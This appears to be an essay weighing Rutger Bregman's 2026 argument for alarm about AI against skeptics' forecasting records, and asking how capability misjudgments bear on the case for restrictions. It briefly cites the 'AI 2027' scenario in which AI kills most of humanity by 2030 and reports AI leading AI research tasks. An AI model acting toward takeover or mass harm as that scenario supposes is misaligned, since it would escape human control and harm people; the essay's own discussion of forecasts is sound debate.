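The historian and writer Rutger Bregman stopped trusting the skeptics altogether. For years he had agreed with critics who called AI a con, and he thought young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. In Bregman (2026), *Yes, you should panic about AI*, published on November 11, he wrote that AI kept learning to do things it was never supposed to learn. He was particularly struck by OpenAI's hundreds of solutions to open mathematical problems, so he checked what the skeptics had predicted.

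His main example was Ed Zitron, an analyst who had repeatedly predicted that AI wouldn't get better and that the bubble could burst at any moment. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. In 2025, for example, Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. A year later, Gemini had 750 million users.

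Bregman contrasted this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman also cited evidence that AI was taking over AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. Anthropic's AI led 1% of the company's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% by August.

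This is good evidence against trusting Zitron's next forecast about AI's abilities, but weaker evidence against skeptics as a group. If many of Zitron's 26 mistakes follow from his belief that AI had peaked, they are not independent. Picking a successful forecaster afterwards is also risky, because some will succeed by luck. If 200 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about six will get all five right. Kokotajlo's forecasts were more specific than coin tosses and deserve more credit, but they were mostly about what AI would do and how people would use it. His being right about web-browsing agents is only modest evidence that AI will kill most of humanity in 2030, as it does in *AI 2027*.

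Bregman divides experts into those who see AI as a hoax and those who expect a catastrophe, which leaves out people who doubt AI's abilities and still want restrictions. Bender and Gebru called for companies to answer for the harm their products cause, and Marcus has wanted safety reviews since 2023. Even if these skeptics underestimated AI, chatbots may still give voters wrong dates and scammers may still use them. More capable AI would make some of their warnings about misuse more urgent.

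A skeptic's poor record of judging AI capabilities weakens their reassurances more than their estimates of the ordinary harm a measure would prevent. LeCun's claim that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity depends entirely on a judgment about capability. Estimates of ordinary harm depend mostly on other evidence, such as counts of fraud or errors.

But underestimating AI can weaken a skeptic's case for restrictions in one way. A person who thinks AI is nearly useless will also think that little is lost by restricting it. If a measure would prevent ordinary harm worth 12 and seems to sacrifice benefits worth only 10, it looks worthwhile even when p is close to zero. If AI is useful enough that the measure would actually sacrifice benefits worth 20, it fails unless it also prevents more harm than the skeptic thought. Gemini's 750 million users make it hard to assume that its benefits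 are close to nothing, though they don't show how large those benefits are.
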